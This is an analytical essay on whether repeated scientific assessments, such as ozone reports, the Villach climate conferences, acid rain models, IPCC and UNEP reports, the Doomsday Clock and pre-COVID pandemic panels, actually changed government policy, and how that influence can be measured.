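Several kinds of evidence help to isolate a report's influence. Dates can rule out some explanations, since a policy announced in spring cannot result from a report published that autumn. Copied wording can show how an idea reached a law or treaty. Interviews fill gaps in the documents, although people may overrate the importance of meetings they attended. Comparisons are the most useful. If two countries receive the same report and only one acts, the findings alone cannot explain the difference. If two reports contain nearly the same findings and only the later one leads to action, something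 besides the science has probably changed.

### The Global Environmental Assessments project

Researchers at Harvard and several partner institutions made such comparisons in the Global Environmental Assessments project, which began in the 1990s. The volume that Clark and colleagues introduce contains nine case studies. Two deal with international agendas and negotiations, four mainly with national responses, and three with local decisions such as what farmers plant and how much groundwater they pump.

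Liliana Andonova's chapter supports the project's view that the process of assessment matters more than the report. She compared how people in Poland and Bulgaria responded to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank, and traced the difference to how the assessors had worked, from collecting data to producing the final reports. David Cash similarly found that farmers' use of information about the High Plains aquifer in the United States depended on networks connecting them with researchers and officials.

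Clark and colleagues also discuss repeated assessment. They advise assessors to develop influence over time, and they found some evidence that assessors learn to do the job better, though they call this finding speculative because it comes from only one or two cases. They chose their cases to explore ideas rather than test them, so the project cannot show how often assessments succeed.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

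Clark and colleagues concluded that an assessment has influence only if potential users think it is relevant to their decisions (salience), scientifically sound (credibility), and the product of a fair process that took account of their concerns (legitimacy). Because these are users' judgements, the same assessment can seem legitimate in Norway but not in India. Meeting all three conditions does not guarantee influence, since a minister may trust a report and still lack the votes to act on it.

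In *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues (2002) describe these conditions as thresholds and warn of tensions among them. If a ministry rated reports from 0 to 10 on each condition and considered only those that scored at least 5 on all three, a change that improved a report on one condition could disqualify it by lowering its score on another below 5.

| Who writes the summary | Salience | Credibility | Legitimacy | Ministry's response |
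|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists alone | 4 | 9 | 5 | Ignores it |
| Scientists and officials together | 7 | 7 | 7 | Considers it |
| Officials alone | 9 | 3 | 7 | Ignores it |

The scientists' version is the most credible, but it lacks salience, which more peer review would not fix. Involving officials makes the summary more useful to the ministry but less credible to anyone who suspects political editing. Timing creates a similar conflict, because another year of review may improve the science but make the report miss the summit where governments needed it. Choosing authors only by their publications can also reduce the report's legitimacy in countries with few researchers.

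The framework is easier to illustrate than to test, because a researcher who knows that a ministry ignored a report can always conclude that officials must have found it irrelevant. A proper test would record officials' judgements of a report before anyone knows what they will do. Maas, Montana and colleagues (2021), in *Effectively empowering*, add the practical objection that organisers have tended to reduce the three conditions to a checklist. They would rather ask which people an assessment helps to act. For example, governments negotiate the IPCC's summaries while campaigners and companies have no vote, so the process favours governments from the start.

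### Ozone reports before and after the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone there. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

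In a series of reports, the US National Academy of Sciences first raised and then lowered its estimate of the eventual loss of ozone, from about 7% in 1976 to 16% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. The estimate was near its lowest when governments signed a first ozone treaty in Vienna in March 1985. That treaty set no limits on CFCs, but the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

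Edward Parson, who wrote the fullest account of the role of assessments in ozone politics, argues that the form of the reports mattered as well as their findings. Several national bodies had issued competing assessments, so governments and companies could quote whichever suited them. An international assessment led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization, completed in 1985 and published in 1986, gave negotiators a common account and made it hard to deny that continued growth in CFC emissions would eventually cause serious ozone losses. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, also thought scientific agreement was indispensable. *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz 1997) reports that he doubted governments could have reached a deal any earlier, largely for that reason.

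The ozone hole, an obvious rival explanation for the Montreal Protocol, explains the treaty's later tightening better than its original terms. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s, a loss that no model had predicted. The discovery caused alarm and may have made delegates more willing to compromise. But scientists had not established the cause when governments met in Montreal, and Benedick recalled that negotiators left the hole out of their discussions. An Antarctic expedition released its evidence that chlorine was responsible two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel also reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced within days that it would stop making the chemicals. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

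Another explanation is that companies could afford to accept regulation. DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when American regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Limits on CFCs would create that market, and international limits would keep American companies from being at a disadvantage to European rivals. Parson points out that producers still had no commercial substitutes for many major uses in 1987, so governments were not just ratifying a change that industry had already made.

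Repeated assessment probably mattered most after governments had agreed the Montreal Protocol. The protocol requires them to review its controls at least every four years using expert assessments, and the expert panels included engineers from companies that used CFCs. Because these engineers found replacements sooner than expected, governments could tighten the limits with less fear of the cost. Each new report informed a scheduled decision and often described new remedies as well as dangers. Few other series of assessments have had such favourable conditions. Climate assessments, for example, deal with carbon dioxide emissions caused by nearly every household and business, whereas only a small number of companies made CFCs.

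### The same climate science, with different advice

The WMO, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions held a conference at Villach, Austria, in October 1985. They had held a similar one there in 1980, which allows an unusually good comparison. In her chapter of the Harvard volume, Wendy Torrance examines why the 1985 assessment changed climate politics when earlier ones had not. Franz, in an earlier study for the same project, compared the two conferences' conclusions in detail.

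| Assessment | Warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide | Advice on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Villach conference, 1980 | 1.5–4.5°C | Do more research; a plan to manage carbon dioxide is premature |
| Villach study conference, 1983 | 1.5–4°C | Do more research on impacts |
| Scientific report prepared for the 1985 conference | 1.5–5.5°C | Data on other greenhouse gases are too poor to guide limits on them |
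| Villach conference, 1985 | 1.5–4.5°C | Take the findings into account in policy; consider a treaty if necessary |

The advice changed even though the estimates hardly moved. The 1985 background report even projected a slower rise in carbon dioxide than the 1980 conference had. Franz attributes the change in advice partly to a finding that other greenhouse gases, such as methane and CFCs, could together bring the equivalent of a doubling of carbon dioxide by about 2030 instead of late in the 21st century. American scientists had made a similar point in 1983, but many of the engineers and biologists at Villach had not worked on climate before. Jill Jäger, who helped edit the background report, recalled the realisation that significant change could come within their own lifetimes.

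The 89 scientists at Villach were also freer to give advice, because they came from 29 countries in a personal capacity and their sponsors had asked for policy recommendations. Seven months earlier, the Vienna ozone treaty had shown that governments could agree on a global atmospheric problem. Thomas Malone, who had chaired an American climate assessment in 1983, had told Congress that the evidence called for "caution not panic". At Villach he said he had changed his mind and that it was time to start work on a treaty. His reversal suggests that repeated assessment may persuade the assessors, but also that they were responding to political events.

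The conference chair, James Bruce, told Franz that the UN bodies used the Villach report mainly as an internal document and ran no publicity campaign. The report reached politics through people who had attended the conference. One of them, Gordon Goodman, advised the World Commission on Environment and Development, a UN-backed group under the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. Several observers credit him with drafting the climate passages of the commission's widely read 1987 report, which paraphrased Villach's conclusions. Scientists who had attended Villach also helped organise workshops in 1987, whose conclusions went into the background paper for a large climate conference in Toronto in June 1988.

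The American heatwave of that month, the best rival explanation, probably increased the attention paid to an effort that was already under way. It brought so many journalists to Toronto that the organisers had to add press rooms, but it cannot explain why Canada had offered in May 1986 to host the conference, or why Brundtland's commission had taken up the climate in 1987. Alarm had also spread in Germany by early 1986, after a warning from the country's physical society, which had studied the issue since the early 1980s. Egon Degens, a German climatologist who attended the Villach conference, later took part in the society's discussions.

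Scientists' influence also had limits. Scientists supplied the idea of an emissions target with a date, but not the number that the Toronto conference adopted. The 1987 workshops estimated that keeping warming to 0.1°C per decade could require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to 66%, while the conference called for a 20% cut by 2005. Franz traces the 20% figure to an energy working group's calculations and pressure from campaigners.

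Villach also illustrates the conflict between credibility and legitimacy. The scientists did not represent governments, so they could speak plainly, but this gave the US Department of Energy grounds to reject their conclusions, and its officials complained that government experts had not prepared the report. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department favoured work on a treaty. The US government compromised by supporting an intergovernmental panel of scientists nominated by governments, which became the IPCC. This gave governments more control over the assessment, but the panel was not free to recommend policy, as the Villach scientists had been.

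### Acid rain in Europe and the United States

Acid rain forms when sulphur and nitrogen pollution from power stations, factories and vehicles dissolves in moisture in the air. It can fall far from its source, which makes control politically difficult, as Menz and Seip (2004) explain. Scandinavian countries worried about damage from pollution that came largely from Britain and the European continent. In 1979, Eastern and Western countries signed a convention on cross-border air pollution, and expert groups have assessed the problem under it ever since.

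Acid rain experts gave negotiators information they could use directly. They estimated critical loads, the amounts of pollution that different ecosystems can absorb without lasting harm, and built a computer model called RAINS to compare ways of staying below them. Suppose removing a tonne of sulphur costs €500 in one country, where a fifth of each tonne emitted falls on a sensitive forest, and €300 in another, where only a twentieth does. Keeping one tonne off the forest then costs €2,500 in the first country and €6,000 in the second. Negotiators can therefore protect the forest more cheaply by asking for larger cuts in the first country, even though each tonne costs more to remove there.

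AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* records that governments used the RAINS model as a basis for negotiating limits. Emissions fell substantially. *Acid rain and air pollution*, a review of 50 years of work on the problem, treats research, monitoring and modelling as the foundation of the agreements. In the Finnish Environment Institute's *Science-policy cooperation has improved air quality in Europe*, the environmental scientist Martin Forsius describes how scientists and policymakers slowly built a culture of trust. These accounts come from people close to the work, but a model that negotiators could use to answer a question they already had offered an obvious advantage over a general warning.

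The assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe over time, but Stacy VanDeveer, in the Harvard volume, attributes this largely to changes in politics rather than in the assessments. After communist rule ended, many of these governments wanted to join the European Union. In *European Politics with a Scientific Face* (1998), VanDeveer found that officials on Europe's edges treated an assessment partly as a sign of where the larger countries intended to take policy. When those countries agreed on what to assess and why, officials elsewhere concluded that they should pay attention.

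On this account, a report can influence a government even if the government learns little science from it. A tenth assessment may also succeed because its powerful sponsors have become more important to the reader. Emissions are a poor measure of the assessments' influence here, because the collapse of heavy industry after 1989 would have reduced pollution anyway.

The best-known case of assessment as a substitute for action is acid rain policy in the United States. In 1980 Congress set up a ten-year research programme on acid rain that cost more than $500 million. The Reagan administration opposed new sulphur controls and argued that more research should come first. Congress finally imposed limits in 1990, before the programme had published its full final assessment. The research gave opponents a respectable reason to wait, but it may not have caused the delay. Legislators from coal-producing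 states had their own reasons to block a bill. Its prospects improved when George H. W. Bush became president and George Mitchell of Maine, a state that suffered from acid rain, became Senate leader.

### Why global assessments had less effect in India

India received the same global assessments as Europe and North America but made less use of them. In *Big Science, Small Impacts – in the South?*, Frank Biermann examined why. He found that assessments of climate and biodiversity had some effect, but that global environmental problems ranked low on the national agenda, India had little independent research capacity on them, and few experts from developing countries took part in the assessments. In Clark and colleagues' terms, the reports lacked salience and legitimacy even when their science was sound.

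A 1991 dispute shows why fairness mattered. The World Resources Institute, an American research group, had ranked India among the largest contributors to global warming. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, two Indian environmentalists, objected that the ranking treated methane from poor farmers' rice fields like carbon dioxide from rich people's cars. They disputed a way of counting that ignored population and need. Greater certainty about the physics would not have answered them, since they did not deny that both gases warm the planet.

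India's interests are a strong rival explanation. A government trying to bring electricity to hundreds of millions of people had reason to resist emission limits no matter who wrote the assessment. Participation and economic interest are also linked, because a country with few climate researchers is likely to be poor and have other priorities. Ambuj Sagar's interview study, *Climate Change Research and Analysis in India*, examined what shapes India's ability to analyze climate change and respond to it, which can help distinguish a lack of capacity from a lack of will.

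Biermann thought that a continuing process such as the IPCC, which can change in response to criticism, would serve developing countries better than a one-time effort such as the Global Biodiversity Assessment. Later events partly support him. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Jairam Ramesh, then India's environment minister, disputed the claim, and in 2009 he launched a network of Indian institutes to carry out national assessments. The IPCC admitted the error in 2010 and tightened its procedures. A body that intends to publish again has a reason and an opportunity to repair its reputation, but its past mistakes also affect how people receive its next report.

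### From the first IPCC report to Kyoto

Governments wanted a climate treaty before they read the IPCC's first assessment. In 1988 the Toronto conference called for one, and the UN General Assembly asked the IPCC to consider what a convention might contain. The IPCC completed its assessment in August 1990, the General Assembly opened negotiations that December, and governments signed the convention in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The short interval between the assessment and the negotiations makes a connection plausible, and the report gave negotiators a common statement of the problem.

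The report also did not resolve the disagreement over how strong the treaty should be. European governments and the United States had the same assessment, but the Europeans wanted binding limits on emissions and the United States refused. The convention set a non-binding aim for industrial countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

The link to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is similar. Governments agreed to negotiate stronger commitments in April 1995, about eight months before the IPCC published its sentence about a "discernible human influence" on the climate. The sentence therefore did not start the negotiations, but it may have affected what governments would accept. In July 1996 the Clinton administration announced that it would support binding targets, citing the new assessment, and ministers from many countries endorsed the report. However, the administration may already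 have been inclined to act and found the report useful in defending its decision.

Scientific agreement alone had little effect on American climate policy. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would exempt developing countries from limits or seriously harm the economy. In early 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that humans had caused most recent warming, and weeks later President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. He then asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. The Academy largely agreed with the IPCC, but Bush did not change his position. His main objections were the cost and the exemption for developing countries, and neither depended on whether humans had caused the warming.

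### Carbon budgets and the Paris agreement

The IPCC's influence on the 2015 Paris agreement is easier to see in the kind of target that governments chose. In 2013 the IPCC reported that warming depends roughly on the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted:

warming ≈ 0.45°C × total emissions in trillions of tonnes.

The IPCC's 2021 report gives a figure of 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted. At 40 billion tonnes a year, a decade of emissions adds 0.4 trillion tonnes and about 0.18°C. Halving annual emissions would halve that rate, but to stop the warming, people must reduce emissions to "net zero", the point at which they remove as much carbon dioxide as they release.

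The Toronto target of a 20% cut left most emissions in place, whereas the Paris agreement calls for a balance between greenhouse gas emissions and removals in the second half of this century. This is a good example of conceptual use, because the finding changed what governments thought a solution had to achieve. In a series of meetings between 2013 and 2015, delegates also asked IPCC authors whether limiting warming to 2°C would be enough. The official summary of these meetings described 2°C as a line to defend rather than a safe level, a point negotiators might not have taken from the printed volumes.

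Other factors better explain why the Paris Agreement was reached at all. China and the United States had announced a joint understanding on emissions in November 2014, solar power was getting cheaper, and the agreement let each country choose its own pledge. Small island states had campaigned for a 1.5°C limit since before the Copenhagen summit of 2009. Maas and colleagues write that the IPCC is generally credited with contributing significantly to Paris, but this general belief is weaker evidence of influence than a traceable change in a delegation's position.

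Critics argue that consensus reports can understate danger. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes and colleagues suggest that scientists who fear accusations of alarmism lean towards less dramatic conclusions. Their best example is the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18–59 cm by the end of this century. It left out possible increases in ice-sheet flow because IPCC scientists could not agree on an estimate. The summary disclosed the omission, but a coastal planner who copied only the range would have missed it. In 2013 the IPCC projected 26–82 cm.

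Not all climate projections have been too cautious. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 model projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007, and found that 14 matched later warming once they allowed for actual emissions. Caution seems most likely to mislead where experts cannot yet quantify a serious risk. Maas and colleagues raise a separate concern, that a panel seeking agreement on solutions may avoid the disputes about values that politicians need to have.

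### The 1.5°C report and net-zero targets

At the Paris climate conference, governments asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C of warming. In the report, published in October 2018, the IPCC estimated that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall 45% by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050 to keep warming within that limit.

Britain is one of the clearest cases of instrumental use, in which an assessment directly informs a decision. A week after the IPCC published its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, ministers asked the government's independent climate advisers whether to change the national target of an 80% cut in emissions by 2050. Drawing on the IPCC's findings, the advisers recommended net zero by 2050 in May 2019, and Parliament made it law in June. In the Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021, governments also repeated the report's figures of a 45% cut in global carbon dioxide emissions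 from 2010 levels by 2030 and net zero around mid-century.

But the British government had already announced in April 2018 that it would seek this advice once the IPCC had reported, so ministers had decided to reconsider the target before they read the findings. School strikes and the Extinction Rebellion protests then made climate a prominent issue in spring 2019, when Theresa May was about to leave office and wanted an achievement. Sweden had adopted a net-zero target for 2045 in 2017, so governments could set one without the report. The report probably influenced the date and strictness of the British law more than the decision to revisit the old target.

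Governments do not always welcome the reports they request. At a UN climate conference in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait opposed a text that would have "welcomed" one such report, and delegates agreed instead to welcome its timely completion.

The 2030 figure also led to the claim that the world had 12 years left. The climate policy researcher Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues argue that such deadlines may backfire by encouraging rushed and risky measures as the date approaches, and cynicism or despair after it passes. Defenders of deadlines reply that companies and ministries need dates to plan power stations and budgets, and that a deadline for a policy differs from a prediction of catastrophe.

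The Toronto target called for carbon dioxide emissions to fall by a fifth by 2005, but global emissions from fossil fuels that year were about a third higher than in 1988. There was no obvious collapse in the standing of climate science afterwards, and two years later the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize. This is only a small piece of evidence about how missed targets affect scientific credibility, since far fewer people had heard of the Toronto target than of the 12-year deadline.

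### What citation counts can measure

Counting references to reports in official documents avoids relying on participants' memories. Lutz Bornmann and colleagues searched policy documents for mentions of 191,276 scientific papers on climate change and reported in 2016 that only 1.2% had been mentioned. Governments can use climate research without citing individual papers, since an official who cites an IPCC report draws on thousands of them. The low count is therefore partly what one would expect if assessments summarize the research well for officials.

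Counts of references to the IPCC would need a suitable comparison. Suppose a ministry publishes 100 climate documents during one assessment cycle, 10 of which cite the IPCC, and 300 in the next, 24 of which cite it. The number of documents citing the IPCC has more than doubled, but their share has fallen from 10% to 8%. The ministry may just be doing more work on the climate, including technical rules that have no reason to mention an IPCC report, so the higher count wouldn't necessarily show growing influence, or the lower share declining influence.

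Counting citations in parliamentary debates raises another problem, because a legislator may cite a report to attack it. Liu and colleagues found that scientific developments drew the attention of the US Congress, but Congress can hold many hearings without passing a law. A researcher could learn more by comparing drafts of a bill from before and after a report, or by checking whether a figure from the report changed a target. A long study of Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which Maas and colleagues cite, found effects ranging from rapid adoption of the commission's recommendations to a diffuse "atmospheric" influence. Nobody could separate this diffuse influence from other influences, and a citation count would miss most of it.

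### The Emissions Gap Report as a test

UNEP has published an Emissions Gap Report every year since 2010, which makes the series a better test of frequent repetition than the IPCC's assessments. Each report estimates how much greenhouse gas the world will emit in a future year under governments' policies or pledges, then calculates the gap between that amount and the amount consistent with a temperature goal. UNEP titled the 2023 edition *Broken Record*, referring both to record temperatures and to a message it had repeated many times.

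That edition estimated global greenhouse gas emissions in 2022 at a record 57.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Even if countries kept their unconditional pledges, emissions in 2030 would be 22 billion tonnes above the level consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C and 14 billion above the level for 2°C. Critics see the yearly reports of such a gap as evidence that the assessments are not working. In 2021 the researchers Bruce Glavovic, Timothy Smith and Iain White argued that governments had broken an unwritten contract under which scientists supply knowledge and governments act on it. They proposed that scientists stop producing IPCC-style assessments until governments did their part.

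The same UNEP report contains the best evidence that governments did change policies during the years of repeated warnings, though by much less than their goal required. When governments adopted the Paris agreement, their existing policies implied that emissions would rise by 16% by 2030. By 2023 the projected rise was 3%. In its 2025 edition, UNEP projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, compared with about 3°C in 2023, although changes in method account for part of the difference.

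Neither argument isolates the effect of the reports. Emissions might have risen faster without them, and much of the improvement came from cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. Government subsidies helped lower their prices, and earlier assessments may have encouraged the subsidies, but no one has measured how much the assessments contributed to the improvement in this way.

The series has also grown more urgent partly because delay makes the required emission cuts steeper. In 2019 UNEP calculated that a path to 1.5°C would have required cuts of 3.3% a year if serious action had begun in 2010, but 7.6% a year starting in 2020. Readers who notice only the stronger language may mistake the effect of delay for exaggeration.

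To show that assessment replaces action, critics would need cases in which a government was ready to act and used the next report as a reason to wait. The American acid rain programme comes close, and the 1980 Villach conference's call for more research could have given governments such a reason. Britain's net-zero law is evidence against the critics, since ministers waited about six months for the IPCC and then changed the law within nine. The people who compile the UNEP report have no power to pass climate laws, and if they stopped, governments would lose a regular public comparison between their promises and their policies. The Transformations Community's *Reimagining Global Environmental Assessments* describes a different remedy, proposed by Elena Bennett, Walter Reid and colleagues, who would turn assessments into continuing processes that help people work through disagreements and trade-offs,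 with the major reports as only one part of the work.

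## Recurring warnings about nuclear weapons, pandemics and nanotechnology

The ozone, acid rain and climate assessments dealt with pollution that scientists could measure, and governments or international bodies sponsored most of them. Expert warnings about non-environmental risks vary more in form. An American magazine sets the symbolic Doomsday Clock without government involvement. Before COVID-19, one panel after another warned of pandemics, usually just after an outbreak. Two British academies reported on nanotechnology in 2004, when few people had heard of it and nobody had shown that it harmed anyone.

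### Who sets the Doomsday Clock

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. Two years later the magazine's cover showed a clock at seven minutes to midnight, with midnight standing for nuclear catastrophe. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose the time because it looked right on the page, according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

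Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, moved the hands of the Doomsday Clock at his own discretion after talking to advisers. When he died in 1973, the job passed to the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, which includes nuclear, climate and technology specialists, as the Bulletin's president explains in *The Doomsday Clock* (The Walrus). The board publishes its reasons every January, but it has no formula for turning evidence into a time, so the Clock only loosely fits the definition of an assessment.

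| Years | Settings, in minutes to midnight unless marked | Main developments behind them |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1953 | 7 (1947), 3 (1949), 2 (1953) | Soviet atomic bomb, then hydrogen bombs |
| 1960–1972 | 7 (1960), 12 (1963), 7 (1968), 10 (1969), 12 (1972) | Arms treaties, interrupted by regional wars and new nuclear powers |
| 1974–1984 | 9 (1974), 7 (1980), 4 (1981), 3 (1984) | India's nuclear test, stalled talks, war in Afghanistan |
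| 1988–1991 | 6 (1988), 10 (1990), 17 (1991) | Missile treaties and the end of the Cold War |
| 1995–2007 | 14 (1995), 9 (1998), 7 (2002), 5 (2007) | Tests in South Asia and North Korea, fear of nuclear terrorism, climate change |
| 2010–2018 | 6 (2010), 5 (2012), 3 (2015), 2½ (2017), 2 (2018) | Brief hope over climate and arms talks, then failure on both |
| 2020–2026 | 100 seconds (2020), 90 (2023), 89 (2025), 85 (2026) | Collapsing arms treaties, war in Ukraine, rivalry between major powers |

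The Bulletin moved the Clock's hands back after the test ban of 1963 and the missile treaties of 1972, 1987 and 1991. Because the treaties came first in these cases, a chart of Clock settings against arms treaties cannot show that the Clock helped bring them about. The Bulletin's own history attributes the 1987 treaty to Ronald Reagan, Mikhail Gorbachev and public opposition to nuclear missiles in Western Europe.

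The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that the Doomsday Clock was further from midnight during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis than in 2007, a much calmer year. Rabinowitch had meant the Clock to record basic changes in the level of danger rather than the ups and downs of a crisis. That purpose is a fair defence of the 1962 setting, but the four moves between 2020 and 2026 are harder to reconcile with it.

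### Whether anyone responds to the Clock

Studies that measure the Clock's effect on news coverage, web searches or public opinion are hard to find. Discover's *The Doomsday Clock's Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being* describes a study that links the Clock's settings to health data. Wars and other crises could affect both people's health and the board's decisions, so the link does not show that anyone reacted to the Clock.

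The Doomsday Clock gets into the news. The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever*, a hostile opinion piece, lists 2023 headlines from the New York Times, CNN, NPR and other outlets, and concedes that the Clock is an amazingly successful publicity stunt. The list doesn't show how much coverage the Clock received overall, but editors were evidently still interested in it after 76 years.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists announces the Doomsday Clock's setting every January, and it left the hands unchanged in 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2024. Researchers could compare news coverage and searches in those years with years when the hands moved, which would help show whether people respond to escalation or just to the yearly event. The 2025 move would be especially useful because it was only one second, which hardly changed the setting but let journalists report a new record.

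Policy changes are harder to trace to the Clock. In *It Is Now 100 Seconds to Midnight* (2020), the Bulletin listed steps that could turn back the Clock, including an extension of New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty in early 2021. But Russia had already offered an extension and Biden had campaigned for one, so the change of American president is enough to explain it. In January 2026, the Bulletin noted in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) that the treaty was about to expire, and complained that the major powers had become more aggressive instead of heeding the previous year's warning.

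### A scale near its end

Critics of the Clock say its hands are so close to midnight that the Bulletin has little room to signal greater danger. In 1991 the Bulletin moved the hands back seven minutes, nearly five times the 85 seconds that now remain. It moved them forward by 30 seconds in both 2017 and 2018, 20 seconds in 2020, 10 in 2023, one in 2025 and four in 2026. The board can always divide the remaining time further, but the moves may become too small to mean anything to readers.

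Measuring each move of the Doomsday Clock as a share of the time left doesn't make the moves much easier to compare. The move from seven minutes to three in 1949 cut the remaining time by 57%, while the move from 89 seconds to 85 cut it by less than 5%. Mediaite's *Stop Taking the 'Doomsday Clock' Seriously* argues that a setting as precise as 90 seconds shows how arbitrary the scale is.

The Bulletin said it switched the Doomsday Clock from minutes to seconds in 2020 to stress the need for action. Its *2020 Doomsday Clock statement* (2020) compares the situation to the two-minute warning in American football, after which teams change strategy and every second counts. In 2025 the Bulletin added that even a one-second move should count as a sign of extreme danger, because the world was already so close to catastrophe.

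This reply explains why a small move can still be serious, but it also means that the size of a move doesn't show how much the danger has changed. If one second means extreme danger, readers cannot tell what four seconds means. The football comparison also suggests a game that is nearly over, but the Clock has stood at two minutes or less since January 2018.

A better defence of the Clock is that only its direction matters. In Esquire Singapore's interview *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, the speaker says the Bulletin asks experts to put nuance aside and judge whether things are getting better or worse. But all eight moves since 2010 have been forward, so the public learns little from another. It would learn more from a move back, and the Clock has plenty of room for one.

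The Doomsday Clock combines nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI into one number. Someone who sees only the time cannot tell which danger grew or what to do about it. Because the Bulletin gives no date or probability, a year without catastrophe cannot prove the setting wrong.

### Pandemic reports before COVID-19

In 2011, a committee reviewing the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic warned that the world was ill prepared for a severe one. It asked governments to create a reserve of emergency health workers and a contingency fund of at least $100 million at the World Health Organization (WHO). Neither existed when Ebola broke out in West Africa, where it killed more than 11,000 people between 2014 and 2016.

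Several new panels then gave similar advice, and this time governments acted on some of it. WHO set up the contingency fund in 2015 and an emergencies programme in 2016. Countries began inviting outside experts to evaluate their defences. In 2017 Norway, Germany, Japan and two foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) with $460 million to develop vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics.

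As at Villach, similar advice had more effect the second time, which suggests that Ebola changed governments' priorities more than the wording of any report did. The false alarm effect may also have weakened the response in 2011, because the 2009 pandemic had turned out milder than feared and some European politicians had accused WHO of exaggerating it. Governments were cutting their budgets after the financial crisis, which may have contributed too.

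In May 2018, WHO and the World Bank convened the independent Global Preparedness Monitoring Board to keep checking on preparedness. Its 15 members included Gro Harlem Brundtland, whose commission had spread the Villach scientists' conclusions three decades earlier. In its first report, *A World at Risk*, published on 18 September 2019, the Board warned that a respiratory disease could spread around the world in 36 hours, kill up to 80 million people and destroy 5% of the world economy. It called for seven urgent actions in areas such as leadership, research and financing.

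The board had also reviewed earlier panels' recommendations. It found that governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all, and described a "cycle of panic and neglect", according to *A World at Risk*, a summary by NACCHO, an association of American local health officials. At the launch, WHO's director-general said that the message was not new but that "we have not been listening" (WHO, *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch*, 2019).

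### Whether governments ignored the warnings

China reported the first cluster of COVID-19 cases 104 days after the board published its report. Few governments could have changed a budget in that time, let alone trained staff or built laboratories. Their failures in early 2020 are therefore very weak evidence about the 2019 report's influence. The earlier warnings gave governments more time to act, so they are a fairer test of whether warnings affect policy.

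Governments had acted on some of those warnings, but with too little funding. CEPI had paid for work at Oxford University on a vaccine against MERS, a related coronavirus, and the Oxford team used the same technology against COVID-19. Dozens of countries had drawn up national preparedness plans by mid-2019, but none had fully funded its plan.

Some governments had also prepared for a different disease. Britain had planned mainly for influenza, and its official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The experts shared this emphasis. At the 2019 launch, WHO's director-general said pandemic flu was what kept him awake at night. An international index published that October, based largely on expert assessment of countries' capacities, ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, and both later had high death tolls.

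After MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the government changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. It approved a COVID-19 test in early February 2020. Other countries had received the same international reports, so South Korea's recent experience with MERS seems to explain its speed better than the reports do.

The board kept publishing reports during and after the pandemic. In 2021 it called for an international agreement on health emergencies and a new way to finance preparedness. The World Bank launched a Pandemic Fund in 2022, and WHO's member states adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the disputed rules on sharing pathogen samples and vaccines for later negotiation. However, other panels and several heads of government had asked for much the same things, and millions of deaths had given everyone a reason to act.

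Governments' interest in pandemic preparedness later weakened, as the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board had feared. In 2023 the board still judged the world's preparedness inadequate, and in January 2025 the United States announced that it would leave WHO. No well-known study separates the board's influence from that of the pandemic.

### Nanotechnology before any confirmed harm

Nanotechnology is the manipulation of matter at a scale of up to about 100 nanometres, or one ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Materials can behave differently at this size. Gold, for example, is normally inert but becomes an effective catalyst. Such changes make the materials useful, but a substance that is harmless in bulk may also be toxic as a fine particle.

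In June 2003 the British science minister, Lord Sainsbury, commissioned a report on nanotechnology from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. It appeared in July 2004 with 21 recommendations, according to Hansard (2005), the record of Parliament. A survey for the report found that only 29% of people in Britain had heard of nanotechnology. The academies concluded that most nanotechnology posed no new risk, but they wanted research on the toxicity of loose manufactured particles and, in the meantime, limits on their release.

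The government responded in early 2005 by promising an immediate research programme and agreeing to independent reviews of its progress after two and five years. The Council for Science and Technology, the government's top science advisers, published the first review, *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies*, in 2007. It compared what ministers had promised with what they had done.

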